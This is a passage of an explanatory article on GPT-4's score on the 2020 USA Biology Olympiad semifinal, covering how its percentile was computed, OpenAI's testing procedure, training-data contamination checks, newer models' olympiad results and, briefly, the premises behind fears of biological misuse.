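# GPT-4's score on the 2020 USA Biology Olympiad semifinal exam

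## The exam, the score and what the percentile compares

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, along with a paper. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's results on more than thirty exams and tests written for people, including the SAT, the American bar exam and three levels of sommelier theory. GPT-4 scored 87 points out of 150 on the 2020 semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad (USABO), a national contest for high-school students, and OpenAI placed that score in the 99th to 100th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, the earlier model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 43, between the 31st and 33rd percentiles.

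A percentile is the share of a group of test-takers who scored at or below a given mark. The USABO figure therefore means that almost nobody in the comparison group scored higher than GPT-4, but how impressive that is depends on who was in the group.

### The contest and its rounds

The USABO selects the four students who represent the United States at the International Biology Olympiad, a yearly competition among teams from more than seventy countries. The Center for Excellence in Education, a nonprofit in Virginia, has run the contest since 2002. Its official name has been USA Biolympiad since 2020.

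USABO's *About the Exams* describes the rounds. Any high-school student whose school registers can take the Open Exam, a 50-minute multiple-choice test. Students who score in the top 10% go on to the semifinal if they are US citizens or permanent residents. The semifinal normally lasts two hours and has three parts. Part A is mostly questions with one right answer. Part B has longer multiple-choice questions, which may have several right answers and may require calculation or close reading of a graph. Part C mixes short answers or essays with sets of true/false statements. The twenty highest scorers attend the National Finals, where they get ten days of teaching and then two days of exams that include about six hours of laboratory work. The best four make the team.

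The Center for Excellence in Education (2020) reported that approximately 10,000 students registered for the 2020 competition, nearly 600 became semifinalists and 20 became finalists. That year's semifinal was an online exam of 100 multiple-choice questions in 90 minutes. The competition's top four students all won medals at an online substitute for the international olympiad, according to the Center for Excellence in Education's *USA Biolympiad Team Members Earn Medals at International Biology Olympiad Challenge 2020* (2020).

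An item from an older paper gives an idea of the questions. It opened the 2015 semifinal, so it is not one of the questions that OpenAI put to GPT-4. USABO (2015) asked students which of five short DNA sequences a restriction endonuclease would most likely cut:

- A. CCCAAA
- B. TAATTA
- C. GAGAGA
- D. GTGCTC
- E. ACTTCA

A restriction endonuclease, or restriction enzyme, is a protein that cuts DNA at a particular short sequence. DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A always facing T and C always facing G. Many of these enzymes have two identical halves, each binding one strand, so they typically recognise a site that reads the same on both strands. To test an option, a student writes down the partner of each letter and then reads the result backwards. Option B, TAATTA, has the partners ATTAAT, which read backwards give TAATTA, so B passes, and it is the only option that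 does. Option C, GAGAGA, has the partners CTCTCT, which read backwards give TCTCTC, so it fails. Option E, ACTTCA, looks like a trap because its letters read the same forwards and backwards, but its opposite strand reads TGAAGT.

That question was worth one point, and a student who knows the rule can answer it in seconds. Others on the exam take more work, such as one where the student has to work back through a series of dilutions from 34 colonies on a plate to the number of bacteria in the original soil sample.

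### The reported scores

The USABO result looks different beside some of the other rows in OpenAI's table.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| USABO semifinal 2020 | 87 / 150 (99th–100th percentile) | 43 / 150 (31st–33rd) |
| AP Biology | 5 out of 5 (85th–100th) | 4 out of 5 (62nd–85th) |
| AMC 10 (mathematics) | 30 / 150 (6th–12th) | 36 / 150 (10th–19th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 (about 90th) | 213 / 400 (about 10th) |

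AP Biology is the exam at the end of a college-level course that many American high schools teach. The AMC 10 is a mathematics contest for students in tenth grade and below. It has 25 questions worth six points each, so GPT-4's 30 points correspond to five right answers, about what random guessing among five options would give. GPT-3.5 did slightly better. OpenAI warns that its AMC percentiles are rough because it had to extrapolate from the previous year's score distributions. GPT-4 placed near the top in a biology olympiad but near the bottom in a mathematics contest for younger students, so its USABO score is poor evidence of general academic strength.

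OpenAI gives the percentiles as ranges because the score data it used groups students together. On AP Biology, 15% of students get the top grade of 5, so a 5 beats 85% of students and ties with the rest, which OpenAI reports as "85th–100th". For the USABO, OpenAI cites a histogram of the 2020 semifinal scores that the organisers published on their website for teachers. A histogram sorts scores into bars, so it shows which bar a score belongs to but not its exact rank within the bar. GPT-4's narrow range suggests that very few students were in the same bar or above it. If OpenAI treated the bars like AP grades, the upper end of 100 means that GPT-4's score of 87 fell in the highest bar with any students in it, or close enough for the percentile to round to 100. OpenAI did not reprint the histogram, so the percentile depends on its reading of the organisers' file.

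### How 58% of the marks can be a top score

GPT-4 scored 87 points out of 150, or 58%, which would be a failing grade in many American classrooms. The semifinal has to be harder than a classroom test because the organisers use it to pick twenty students from several hundred very good ones. They couldn't do that if many of the students got nearly everything right.

The marking is another reason even strong students lose a lot of marks. Under the rules the USABO organisers now publish, a Part B question with several right answers earns its two points only if the student selects all of them. A set of four true/false statements earns 1 point for four correct judgements, 0.6 for three, 0.2 for two and nothing for fewer. A student who guesses all four can expect about 0.29 points (1/16 × 1 + 4/16 × 0.6 + 6/16 × 0.2), compared with 0.5 if the statements were marked separately for a quarter-point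 each. These rules may not have applied in exactly this form in 2020.

Results from other years are consistent with this. Most of those below come from BioMastery's *USABO preparation*, a page of past results on a commercial coaching site. The 2025 figures come from a post on the same site, martyna p's *USABO 2025 Open Exam Results* (2025). The finalist cut-off is the lowest semifinal score that earned a place at the National Finals.

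| Semifinal | Maximum | Average | Highest score | Finalist cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 237 | 90.0 (38%) | 169 (71%) | 134 (57%) |
| 2013 | 208 | 100.3 (48%) | 164 (79%) | 139.3 (67%) |
| 2017 | 204 | 103.4 (51%) | 156.8 (77%) | 138.9 (68%) |
| 2025 | 175 | 67.6 (39%) | 115.6 (66%) | 95.5 (55%) |

The best student in the country scored below 80% in every one of these years. The exam's difficulty also varies considerably from year to year. A score of 58% would have cleared the cut-off in 2012 and 2025 but missed it by a wide margin in 2013 and 2017, so the raw percentage means little without the results of the students who took the same exam.

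BioMastery, a coaching site, lists a 2020 finalist cut-off of 73.35 out of 150 (49%), which is 13.65 points below GPT-4's score. This cut-off is unofficial, and the organisers' announcement of the 2020 finalists doesn't include scores. At least one entry in the site's list looks wrong. It gives 73.5 as the finalist cut-off for 2024, but the same page lists 73.5 as the lowest score in that year's top 50. If the 2020 entry has the same mistake, the real cut-off was higher than 73.35.

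Even then GPT-4 would very probably have cleared it, judging by its percentile. The top 1% of nearly 600 semifinalists is about six people, while the 20 finalists make up a little over 3%. At most six or so students beat GPT-4's score, so it was well inside the top 20, whatever the exact cutoff was.

The figure of 600 counts the students whom the organisers selected for the semifinal, and fewer may have taken it. BioMastery reports that 7,766 students registered for the 2014 Open Exam and 6,194 took it. Semifinalists have more reason to turn up, and some absences would make little difference. If 500 students took the semifinal, the top 1% would be five people instead of six, and the finalists would be 4% of the group.

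### Who is in the reference group

GPT-4's USABO percentile compares its score with those of a reference group, the 2020 semifinalists. These students had already passed a first round that eliminates about nine in ten entrants, and most entrants are keen on biology. GPT-4's percentile among all American high-school students would therefore be higher, but only slightly, because it is already near the top of the scale.

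GPT-3.5's results show more clearly how the comparison group affects a percentile. Even at around the 32nd percentile on the semifinal, the older model matched or outscored something like 190 students who had placed near the top of a national contest. On AP Biology, where the reference group is everyone who took the exam, it scored between the 62nd and 85th percentiles. The choice of group probably explains a good part of that gap, though not all of it, because the exams also differ.

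The bar exam shows how much a percentile can change when only the comparison group changes. GPT-4's 90th percentile on that exam was one of the headline results in March 2023. It appears in *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* (Capelouto, 2023), an early news summary that omits the biology score. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined where the figure came from. The benchmark was the February sitting of the bar exam in Illinois. Martínez pointed out in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and that repeat takers tend to score lower than first-time takers.

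He then took the same GPT-4 score and compared it with other groups:

| Reference group for the bar exam | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | not given |
| July test-takers | below the 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez considered first-time takers the most accurate comparison, or those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the researchers who produced the original figure reject his conclusion. The dispute is about which comparison is fair. GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, but its rank drops from the top tenth to just below the middle as the comparison group changes.

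Comparison with February candidates raised GPT-4's bar exam percentile, because they were weaker than bar candidates in general. The USABO percentile does not have this weakness, since semifinalists are much stronger than biology students in general. Martínez's last and hardest comparison was with people who passed the bar, and the USABO equivalent is the 20 finalists. If about six students beat GPT-4, it matched or beat about 14 of the finalists, which would put it near the 70th percentile of that group. This is a rough estimate from rounded numbers, and the true figure could be higher because the 99th percentile is the bottom of OpenAI's range.

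A similar calculation can't place GPT-4 among biologists, because everyone in the reference group was a high-school student and no one has published a distribution of graduate students' or working scientists' scores on the 2020 paper. Some of them would surely do worse than the finalists, who had spent months preparing for questions on subjects from plant anatomy to animal behaviour. A professional biologist may not have thought about half of those subjects since college.

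## How the model was tested and what the exam leaves out

Students take the semifinal in one timed, proctored sitting. GPT-4 received the questions as text, each in a separate prompt, and OpenAI collected the answers. An appendix to the technical report describes the procedure, and some of its details affect how far the score of 87 can be trusted.

### The prompt and the two-step answer

OpenAI began each multiple-choice prompt with worked examples from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the correct answer. This technique, called few-shot prompting, shows the model what form its answer should take. The sample prompt OpenAI published, for AP Art History, has five solved problems followed by the new one. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), or a little under 400 words, before picking a letter.

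The order of explanation and answer matters because a language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A model that explains first can use the explanation as scratch paper. If a genetics problem requires multiplying three probabilities, it can write down each step before answering, which a model that must answer immediately can't do. The explanations themselves were not graded.

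The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.3 changes them to about 79% and 21%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token. OpenAI used 0.3 for the explanation, which leaves some room for chance, and 0 for the answer letter.

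On most of the other exams, OpenAI took the answer letter directly from the model's explanation. The USABO run had the separate second step because of a code mismatch that OpenAI noticed only later and believes had minimal effect.

### One run on an early version

For most multiple-choice exams, OpenAI adjusted its method on one paper and then ran a second, held-back paper once. It had no practice paper for the USABO, so it used its settings from AP Biology and ran the semifinal once. The score therefore wasn't inflated by trying many prompts on the semifinal and keeping the best result. But AP Biology is a much easier exam (GPT-4 got 97% of its multiple-choice questions right), and the same settings may not work as well on an olympiad. If using them affected the score, they more likely lowered it than raised it.

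GPT-4's score also partly reflects luck, because it comes from a single run at a temperature of 0.3. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models the 2026 chemistry olympiad several times, and the least stable model's scores differed by up to 4.95 points out of 60. As a rough guide, the same relative difference on the USABO exam would be about 12 points, slightly less than GPT-4's margin over the unofficial finalist cut-off. The chemistry questions were open-ended, so scores on a multiple-choice exam may well vary less.

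OpenAI also tested an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one it released. This was a snapshot, a saved version of the model still in development, from 16 December 2022. For the other multiple-choice exams OpenAI used a snapshot from 1 March 2023. OpenAI argues that one late stage of training, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model, barely affects exam results. Across its multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% without that stage and 74.0% with it. But some individual scores changed much more, rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper and falling from 66.7% to 57.8% on AP Calculus. The USABO isn't in that comparison, and the released GPT-4 could have scored several points higher or lower than 87.

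### Figures turned into words

Biology olympiad papers rely heavily on graphs, family trees and microscope images. OpenAI's staff transcribed all the images in the semifinal into words, "as objectively as possible", and gave GPT-4 the text. OpenAI's table of results lists a USABO score of 87 for GPT-4 both with and without vision. The model got the same words both times, so the scores don't show whether seeing the images would have helped, or whether GPT-4 could read a graph or a micrograph.

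A transcription can make a question easier. If a student has to find the height at which a graph of an enzyme's reaction rate flattens out, a description saying that the curve levels off near 100 gives the answer away. Similarly, a student looking at a micrograph of a dividing cell has to recognise the stage of division, but a model given the description "chromosomes lined up across the middle of the cell" only has to know the stage's name. A transcription can also make a question harder by leaving out the detail on which the answer depends, or by turning a food web that a student takes in at a glance into a long paragraph. Without OpenAI's transcriptions, nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

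Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on newer models by giving twelve of them four image-dependent questions from the International Biology Olympiad in three forms. The models averaged 85.8% with the original image, 85.0% with a careful description and 76.5% with no visual information. The difference between the first two scores is too small to distinguish from chance. Four questions are a small sample, and these models are more than three years newer than the GPT-4 snapshot, but the result suggests that a good transcription doesn't distort a biology score much. More surprisingly, the models lost only about nine points without any visual information, so most of the marks on these questions were available from the wording and background knowledge.

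### The format of the 2020 paper

The semifinal usually includes short written answers. In its *2024 USA Biology Olympiad Semifinal Exam Student Honor Code Certification Form* (2024), USABO told students to write each one on a separate sheet of paper. The Center for Excellence in Education described the 2020 exam as entirely multiple-choice. If OpenAI used that exam, GPT-4 did not have to write any answers for a human to mark.

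The students had 90 minutes for 100 questions, an average of 54 seconds each, while OpenAI mentions no time limit for the model. Some students presumably ran out of time or guessed at the end, which lowered the scores used to calculate GPT-4's percentile.

One of OpenAI's tables lists 150 for the USABO in a column headed "#questions". This is almost certainly the maximum score, so it probably doesn't contradict the organisers. According to the same table, OpenAI found 3.00% of the exam's questions in GPT-4's training data. That is exactly 3 questions out of 100, but it would be 4.5 out of 150, which is impossible. The column also gives the maximum score for the bar exam, 400.

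A hundred questions could add up to 150 points. In the older marking rules that BioMastery reproduces, Part A questions are worth one point and Part B questions two, so fifty of each would give the right total, though this split is a guess. If it is correct, and ignoring partial credit, GPT-4 could have earned 87 points with between 44 and 68 right answers, depending on which questions it got right.

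Partial credit contributed to the score. OpenAI also gives the score as 58.17% of the maximum, which works out at 87.25 points. USABO's current rule for true/false questions, which awards 1, 0.6 or 0.2 points per set, may explain part of this if the organisers already used it in 2020. But no sum of those values ends in .25, so at least one question must have been marked differently.

### Laboratory work and research

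The USABO organisers choose their team using a practical exam as well as written testing. The practical exam, held at the National Finals, takes about six hours and tests laboratory technique, data interpretation and problem solving at the bench. A student with GPT-4's score would still have had to show in that exam that they could carry out an experiment.

The International Biology Olympiad, whose curriculum the American contest follows, shows more clearly how much a written exam leaves out. *Assessing High Performers in the Life Sciences* classified 703 questions and laboratory tasks from six of the international contests held between 1993 and 2017. Planning or carrying out an investigation came up in 63% of the laboratory tasks but almost never in the theory papers. The theory papers did test more than memory. By 2017, 93% of their questions involved analysing or using data, about three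 times the share in the 1990s.

Across both kinds of exam, fewer than 5% of the items asked students to pose a question, construct an explanation or argue from evidence. Even in the laboratory, students mostly followed a procedure someone else had designed. No olympiad tests a researcher's work of deciding what is worth investigating, designing the experiment and working out why it failed, which usually takes months.

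### Where models stand in 2025 and 2026

The best models now outscore the best student on a biology olympiad theory exam. Zhao and colleagues tested fourteen models, released between December 2025 and May 2026, on the theory questions from the 2023 International Biology Olympiad.

| Model or human reference | Score out of 453 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, February 2026) | 431 (95%) |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | 415 (92%) |
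| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, April 2026) | 407 (90%) |
| Best human contestant | 395.4 (87%) |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, March 2026) | 358 (79%) |
| Gold medal threshold | 354.7 (78%) |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro (Xiaomi, April 2026), the lowest of the fourteen | 317 (70%) |
| Silver medal threshold | 293.1 (65%) |

Seven of the fourteen beat the best human contestant, and the other seven reached at least the silver threshold. The human contestants were the top four students from each country, a far stronger group than the semifinalists GPT-4 was compared with.

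The comparison shares some weaknesses with OpenAI's. It covers only theory, and the models again worked from text. The organisers had also put the exam online in August 2025, before any of the fourteen models came out, so the questions may have been in their training data. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, provides a partial check. Google released it in June 2025, before the exam went online, and it scored 404, still ahead of the best student. Zhao and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the questions weren't in its training data.

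Most of the remaining errors do not come from gaps in knowledge. The models earned 91% of the marks in biochemistry but 64% on interpreting experimental data, although the second figure is based on only 14 graded answers, perhaps a single question put to each model. One question described four experiments on how female guppies choose mates and asked which hypothesis each experiment tested. Several strong models swapped two of the four, confusing a control for how active the males were with a control for whether the females preferred one side of the tank.

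Tests built from everyday research tasks are harder for models, and the results are more mixed. The best known is LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of multiple-choice tasks that includes finding a result in the literature, looking up a database record and spotting the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Human experts average 73.2% on four of its parts. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which presents a literature-search tool for AI systems, found that GPT-5.4 scored well below that. Models have passed the human score on another part, on planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA.

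*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder version with more than 1,900 tasks. It drops most of the multiple-choice options and makes models find more of the material themselves. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The questions about figures have three levels of difficulty. The model receives the figure in the easiest, the whole paper in the next, and only the question in the hardest, where it has to find the paper. The models did very well when given the figure and much worse when they had to look for it. Searching specialised databases was among their weakest areas, even with web access. They also made mistakes on tasks that required exact handling of a DNA sequence thousands of letters long, which ordinary laboratory software does routinely.

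Laurent and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models that are older than the ones that beat the best olympiad student. Newer models may have closed part of the gap. The benchmark also leaves out hands-on lab work and projects that run for days or weeks.

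## Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

Most of GPT-4's training data ended more than a year after the 2020 semifinal, so the model may have been trained on some of the questions before OpenAI tested it on them. The presence of test questions in training data is called contamination, and a contaminated score partly measures memory.

OpenAI says that nearly all of GPT-4's pre-training data dates from September 2021 or earlier, with a small amount of later text. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The Center for Excellence in Education announced the finalists before the August 2020 substitute for the international olympiad, so students must have taken the semifinal before then.

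Past semifinal papers are easy to find online. Biolympiads' *USABO Semifinal Exam Past Papers* (2017), a page on a coaching site with no ties to the contest, lists the semifinals from 2003 to 2013, nearly all with answer keys. The site offers newer ones to visitors who register. Another website hosts the 2018 paper. The coaching site also sells a printed book, Biolympiads' *USABO Semifinal Exams 2016-2020 Worked Solutions*, for students who have found the papers free online without solutions.

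It is less clear when the 2020 paper became public. OpenAI used either the most recent publicly available official papers or practice exams from books it bought. It ran the USABO test in December 2022, so presumably the 2021 and 2022 semifinals weren't public yet. If the organisers hold papers back that long, the 2020 paper may have come out only after September 2021. But this inference relies on OpenAI's general description of how it chose dozens of exams, and a student or teacher could have posted questions earlier.

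### How OpenAI looked for copies

OpenAI searched the pre-training data for pieces of each exam question:

1. It removed all spaces and symbols from the question and from the training text, leaving only letters and digits. "The frog's heart has three chambers" becomes "Thefrogshearthasthreechambers".
2. It picked three strings of 50 characters at random from the question, or used the whole question if it was shorter than that.
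3. It flagged the question if any of the three strings appeared anywhere in the training text.
4. It worked out the exam score again without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

Suppose a question has 300 characters and the training data contains a copy with one character changed near the middle. Of the question's 251 possible 50-character strings, 50 include the changed character, so a random string has about a 20% chance of including it. The check would miss the copy only if all three random strings included that character, and the chance of that is about 0.8%.

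The same calculation for other kinds of copy shows where the check fails:

| Copy of a 300-character question in the training data | Chance that the check flags it |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% |
| One altered character near the middle | 99% |
| Only the first half of the question | 79% |
| One altered character in every 60 | 49% |
| A change at least every 50 characters | 0% |

A paraphrase usually changes something every few words, so it belongs in the last row. Copies of short questions are also easy to miss. If a question has only 100 characters, changing one in the middle hides the copy about 94% of the time.

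OpenAI's staff had described the USABO's figures in words, which may have made copies of the questions slightly harder to find. If the check ran on the text with these descriptions, a string taken entirely from a description couldn't match a copy of the original exam. A question that was half description would then have about the same chance of being flagged as the half-copied question in the table.

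OpenAI acknowledges that the check can miss a copied question if the wording differs slightly. It also warns of false positives, partly because the check looked only at the questions. A flag therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 had seen the right answer. OpenAI did not check the data from the later stage of training that uses people's ratings, but argues that this much smaller set is unlikely to contain any particular question.

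*The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, an article in the newsletter The Kaitchup, criticises checking only three strings from each question. A long bar exam question can contain 1,500 such strings, so the check could easily miss a passage that someone had quoted and discussed online. This matters less for an olympiad question of a few hundred characters.

### The three flagged questions

OpenAI flagged 3% of the USABO semifinal as material GPT-4 may have seen in training. GPT-4 earned 58.17% of the marks on the whole exam, 28.89% on the flagged material and 58.17% on the rest.

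GPT-4 scored much lower on the questions flagged as already seen, but they are too small a part of the exam to support any conclusion. They make up 3% of the 150 points, or 4.5 points, the value of three average questions on a 100-question paper. GPT-4 earned about 1.3 of those points, compared with the 2.6 it would have earned at its overall rate. One more right answer to a two-point question would have raised its score on them from 29% to 73%.

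The last of the three percentages doesn't follow from the others. If GPT-4 scored 28.89% on 3% of the exam and 58.17% overall, it must have scored about 59.1% on the remaining 97%. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The USABO is also the only partly flagged exam for which OpenAI's table doesn't give the difference between the overall score and the score on the unflagged questions, so perhaps nobody calculated that score and the overall one was copied in its place. Correcting the figure would raise it by less than one percentage point.

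The flagged questions may not be copies. OpenAI also flagged one of the 25 questions on the 2022 AMC 10 mathematics contest, which took place in November, about three months after GPT-4 finished training. That match almost certainly came from stock wording or from a similar older problem. The 3% rate for the biology exam is no higher than the rate for this contest, which GPT-4 could not have seen. Biology exams use stock wording too. "Which of the following best describes the function of the Golgi apparatus" is more than 50 characters long without its spaces, and many worksheets could contain it.

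Results from the larger exams show that flagged and unflagged questions can differ in difficulty. OpenAI flagged 39 of 100 questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. GPT-4 got 64% of those right and 84% of the others. Having seen a question shouldn't make it harder, so the flagged ones were probably harder to begin with. The Kaitchup makes the same point about OpenAI's comparisons in general, noting that removing the flagged questions leaves a different exam, which no human has taken.

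### The Codeforces comparison

The strongest evidence that GPT-4 memorised test questions comes from programming. Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and keeps the old problems online. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a test by Horace He, who gave GPT-4 problems from the site's easy category. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

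Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy Codeforces problems from different dates in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. These dates closely match the end of its training data. When they gave it only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the right contest, though it had no internet access. OpenAI's own Codeforces test used recent problems, and GPT-4 placed below the 5th percentile.

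The two critics call OpenAI's string search "a brittle method" because it would miss a copy of a question with the names and numbers changed. They think it unlikely that OpenAI avoided contamination on its other exams, but they also concede in AI Snake Oil that there is no clean way to separate old questions from new ones on those exams. Every question on the 2020 USABO paper, for example, dates from before September 2021.

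The written part of AP Biology is a partial substitute, because OpenAI used the 2022 questions, which students first saw after nearly all of the training data had been collected. The check flagged none of the six questions, and GPT-4 earned 85% of the marks. AP Biology is much easier than the USABO, and the small amount of later training data might have included the questions. But GPT-4's biology scores did not collapse on new questions as its programming scores did.

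The two subjects also test different abilities. A programmer usually has to devise a method for a new contest problem, whereas many biology questions, even hard ones, test facts and rules that have been in textbooks for decades. GPT-4 could learn the rule about restriction enzymes from a textbook and apply it to a new sequence, which teachers would count as knowing the subject. The same difference may explain why GPT-4 scored about as well as random guessing on the 2022 AMC 10, although a critic could point out that this exam, unlike the USABO, was too new to have leaked into the training data.

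### What newer searches find

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its search for the exam questions in GPT-4's training data, because the data is secret. Researchers have since studied OpenAI's search method on public collections of text, and their findings have mixed implications for the USABO score.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index that can search 46 terabytes of web text for exact strings. They searched for the 50-character strings starting at every word of a question, instead of three at random, and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of those strings appeared in the text. In one large web collection, 27.7% of a sample of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, were contaminated. Across all the tests they checked, most contaminated questions appeared on a web page that also gave the correct answer.

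OpenAI had reported contamination of only about 0.6% for MMLU. The three-string sampling can't explain such a large difference, because three random draws would miss a question with 80% of its strings in the data less than 1% of the time. The collections of text must differ, or OpenAI must have prepared the text differently. But OpenAI flagged 25% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while Xu and colleagues found no contaminated HumanEval problems in the same web collection. Contamination in one collection is therefore a poor guide to contamination in another.

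A bigger weakness of exact matching is that it can miss reworded copies. The search tool in *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) looks for strings with similar meanings and finds test questions that an exact search overlooks, including copies that change "Alice has 8 pens" to "Alice has 5 pens". Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about this kind of change.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much OpenAI's method misses. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish that data, for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach a model to solve a test problem but are worded differently from it. They found at least one for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. GPT-4's 50-character check caught 6.5% of the Codeforces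 duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the methods they ran on each set combined caught only 10.9% and 0.6%.

The check would look better on the USABO than it does in these figures. Most of the Codeforces duplicates, 63%, were different problems that needed the same algorithm, which a string search could not be expected to find. The nearest equivalent in biology might be a textbook paragraph that explains the principle behind an exam question, and a model that learned from it would not be cheating.

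Training on similar questions can raise a model's score even if none of the actual questions leak. Spiesberger and colleagues took 250 murder-mystery puzzles from a reasoning test and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of them. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%, while its score on a different detective test stayed near chance. In a more realistic experiment, three small models gained 10 to 11 percentage points on unseen puzzles even though reworded puzzles made up only 5% of their training examples. Training on reworded logic puzzles, though, gave little or no benefit.

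GPT-4 could have gained in this way from the older semifinal papers online. That seems fair in a comparison with students, who also practise on past papers. It would matter more in predicting how GPT-4 handles biology questions unlike the olympiad's. The models in these experiments were far smaller than the leading ones, and the size of the effect on GPT-4 is unknown.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of another test, a set of logic puzzles, in data from a late stage of Olmo 3's training. Olmo 3's developers had checked for contamination and have since fixed the error. Their mistake weakens OpenAI's case for leaving its late-stage data unchecked, though OpenAI's data may have had little in common with Olmo 3's.

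### How much memorisation it would take

A rough calculation shows how many questions GPT-4 would have had to memorise for its score to be seriously misleading. The calculation is not OpenAI's. It assumes that GPT-4 earned every point on the memorised questions and that these were as difficult as the rest of the exam. If *m* is the memorised share of the exam and *p* is the share of points that GPT-4 earned on everything else, then:

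87 = 150 × *m* + 150 × (1 − *m*) × *p*

If GPT-4 had memorised about 18% of the exam (*m*), its score on the unseen questions (*p*) would have been only 48.9%, equivalent to the unofficial finalist cut-off of 73.35 points. If it had memorised about 41%, *p* would have been 28.7%, equivalent to GPT-3.5's score of 43 points.

Both results depend on GPT-4 earning full marks on the questions it had memorised. If it earned only 80% of those points, the required shares would rise to 29% and 57%. A higher finalist cut-off would lower the required share. If the cut-off were 80 points, memorising 10% of the exam would be enough.

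On a 100-question exam, 18% is about 18 questions. If the pre-training data had contained exact copies of 18 questions, the check would have flagged nearly all of them, but it flagged three. At least 15 would have had to enter the training data as reworded or badly garbled copies, or through the unchecked late-stage data, and GPT-4 would also have needed to learn the right answers. That is possible, but it would take far more than a few students discussing questions on a forum. If GPT-4 had memorised five questions, its performance on the others would still correspond to about 84 points out of 150.

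## From biology knowledge to fears of misuse

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 includes a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the developer's safety work. One passage covers nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI had asked experts to try to get dangerous information from the model, a practice called red teaming.

The experts put questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened their research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI thought this would be most useful to people without scientific training, because the model could find obscure public information and explain it simply. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon, since an attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment. Many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, and the longer ones were more likely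 to contain mistakes.

The passage doesn't mention the USABO or any other exam. Other warnings from the period were also about chatbots' answers or about AI in general. Science|Business quoted a 2023 preprint warning that chatbots would make pandemic agents accessible "even to people with little or no laboratory training". The article also said that the chatbots had left out key steps and that some experts thought the danger was far off. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) recounts similar warnings from the heads of leading AI companies and from Kamala Harris, then the US vice president. There is no sign that the USABO score prompted any of these warnings.

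### The four premises

The fear that a model like GPT-4 could help someone carry out a biological attack depends on four premises:

1. The model knows a lot of biology, including the parts an attacker would need.
2. Some people who want to carry out an attack are held back by a lack of knowledge.
3. The model helps them more than search engines, textbooks and published papers already do.
4. The developer's safeguards don't prevent this.

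GPT-4's semifinal score supports only the first premise, and only in part, because the exam covers all of biology and wasn't designed to cover what an attacker would need. The score is poor evidence for the third premise, since much of what the exam tests is in textbooks. The second premise is about attackers, and the fourth is about requests that a model should refuse, which the exam doesn't contain.

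In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argue that a model that does badly on biology tests probably adds very little risk, but that a good result is ambiguous. By that reasoning, GPT-4's 87 points were less informative than a low score would have been. They removed one reason for reassurance but didn't show that the model was dangerous.

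Past attacks give some support to the second premise. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, attributes the failure of a biological attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium it used. The report also cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Of these, 36, or about 0.02%, used a biological weapon, and their median death toll was zero. Lack of knowledge could explain why such attacks are rare and mostly fail, but so could a lack of interest among terrorists, or other obstacles.

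*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary from the makers of a virology test, says that a few hundred people from top virology programmes have the relevant skills and have shown no inclination to start a pandemic. It argues that if chatbots gave the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, the chance of someone deliberately releasing a pathogen would rise by orders of magnitude. The argument holds only if a chatbot makes an untrained person about as capable as a virologist, which is a much stronger claim than the third premise.

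### Skill, equipment and organisation

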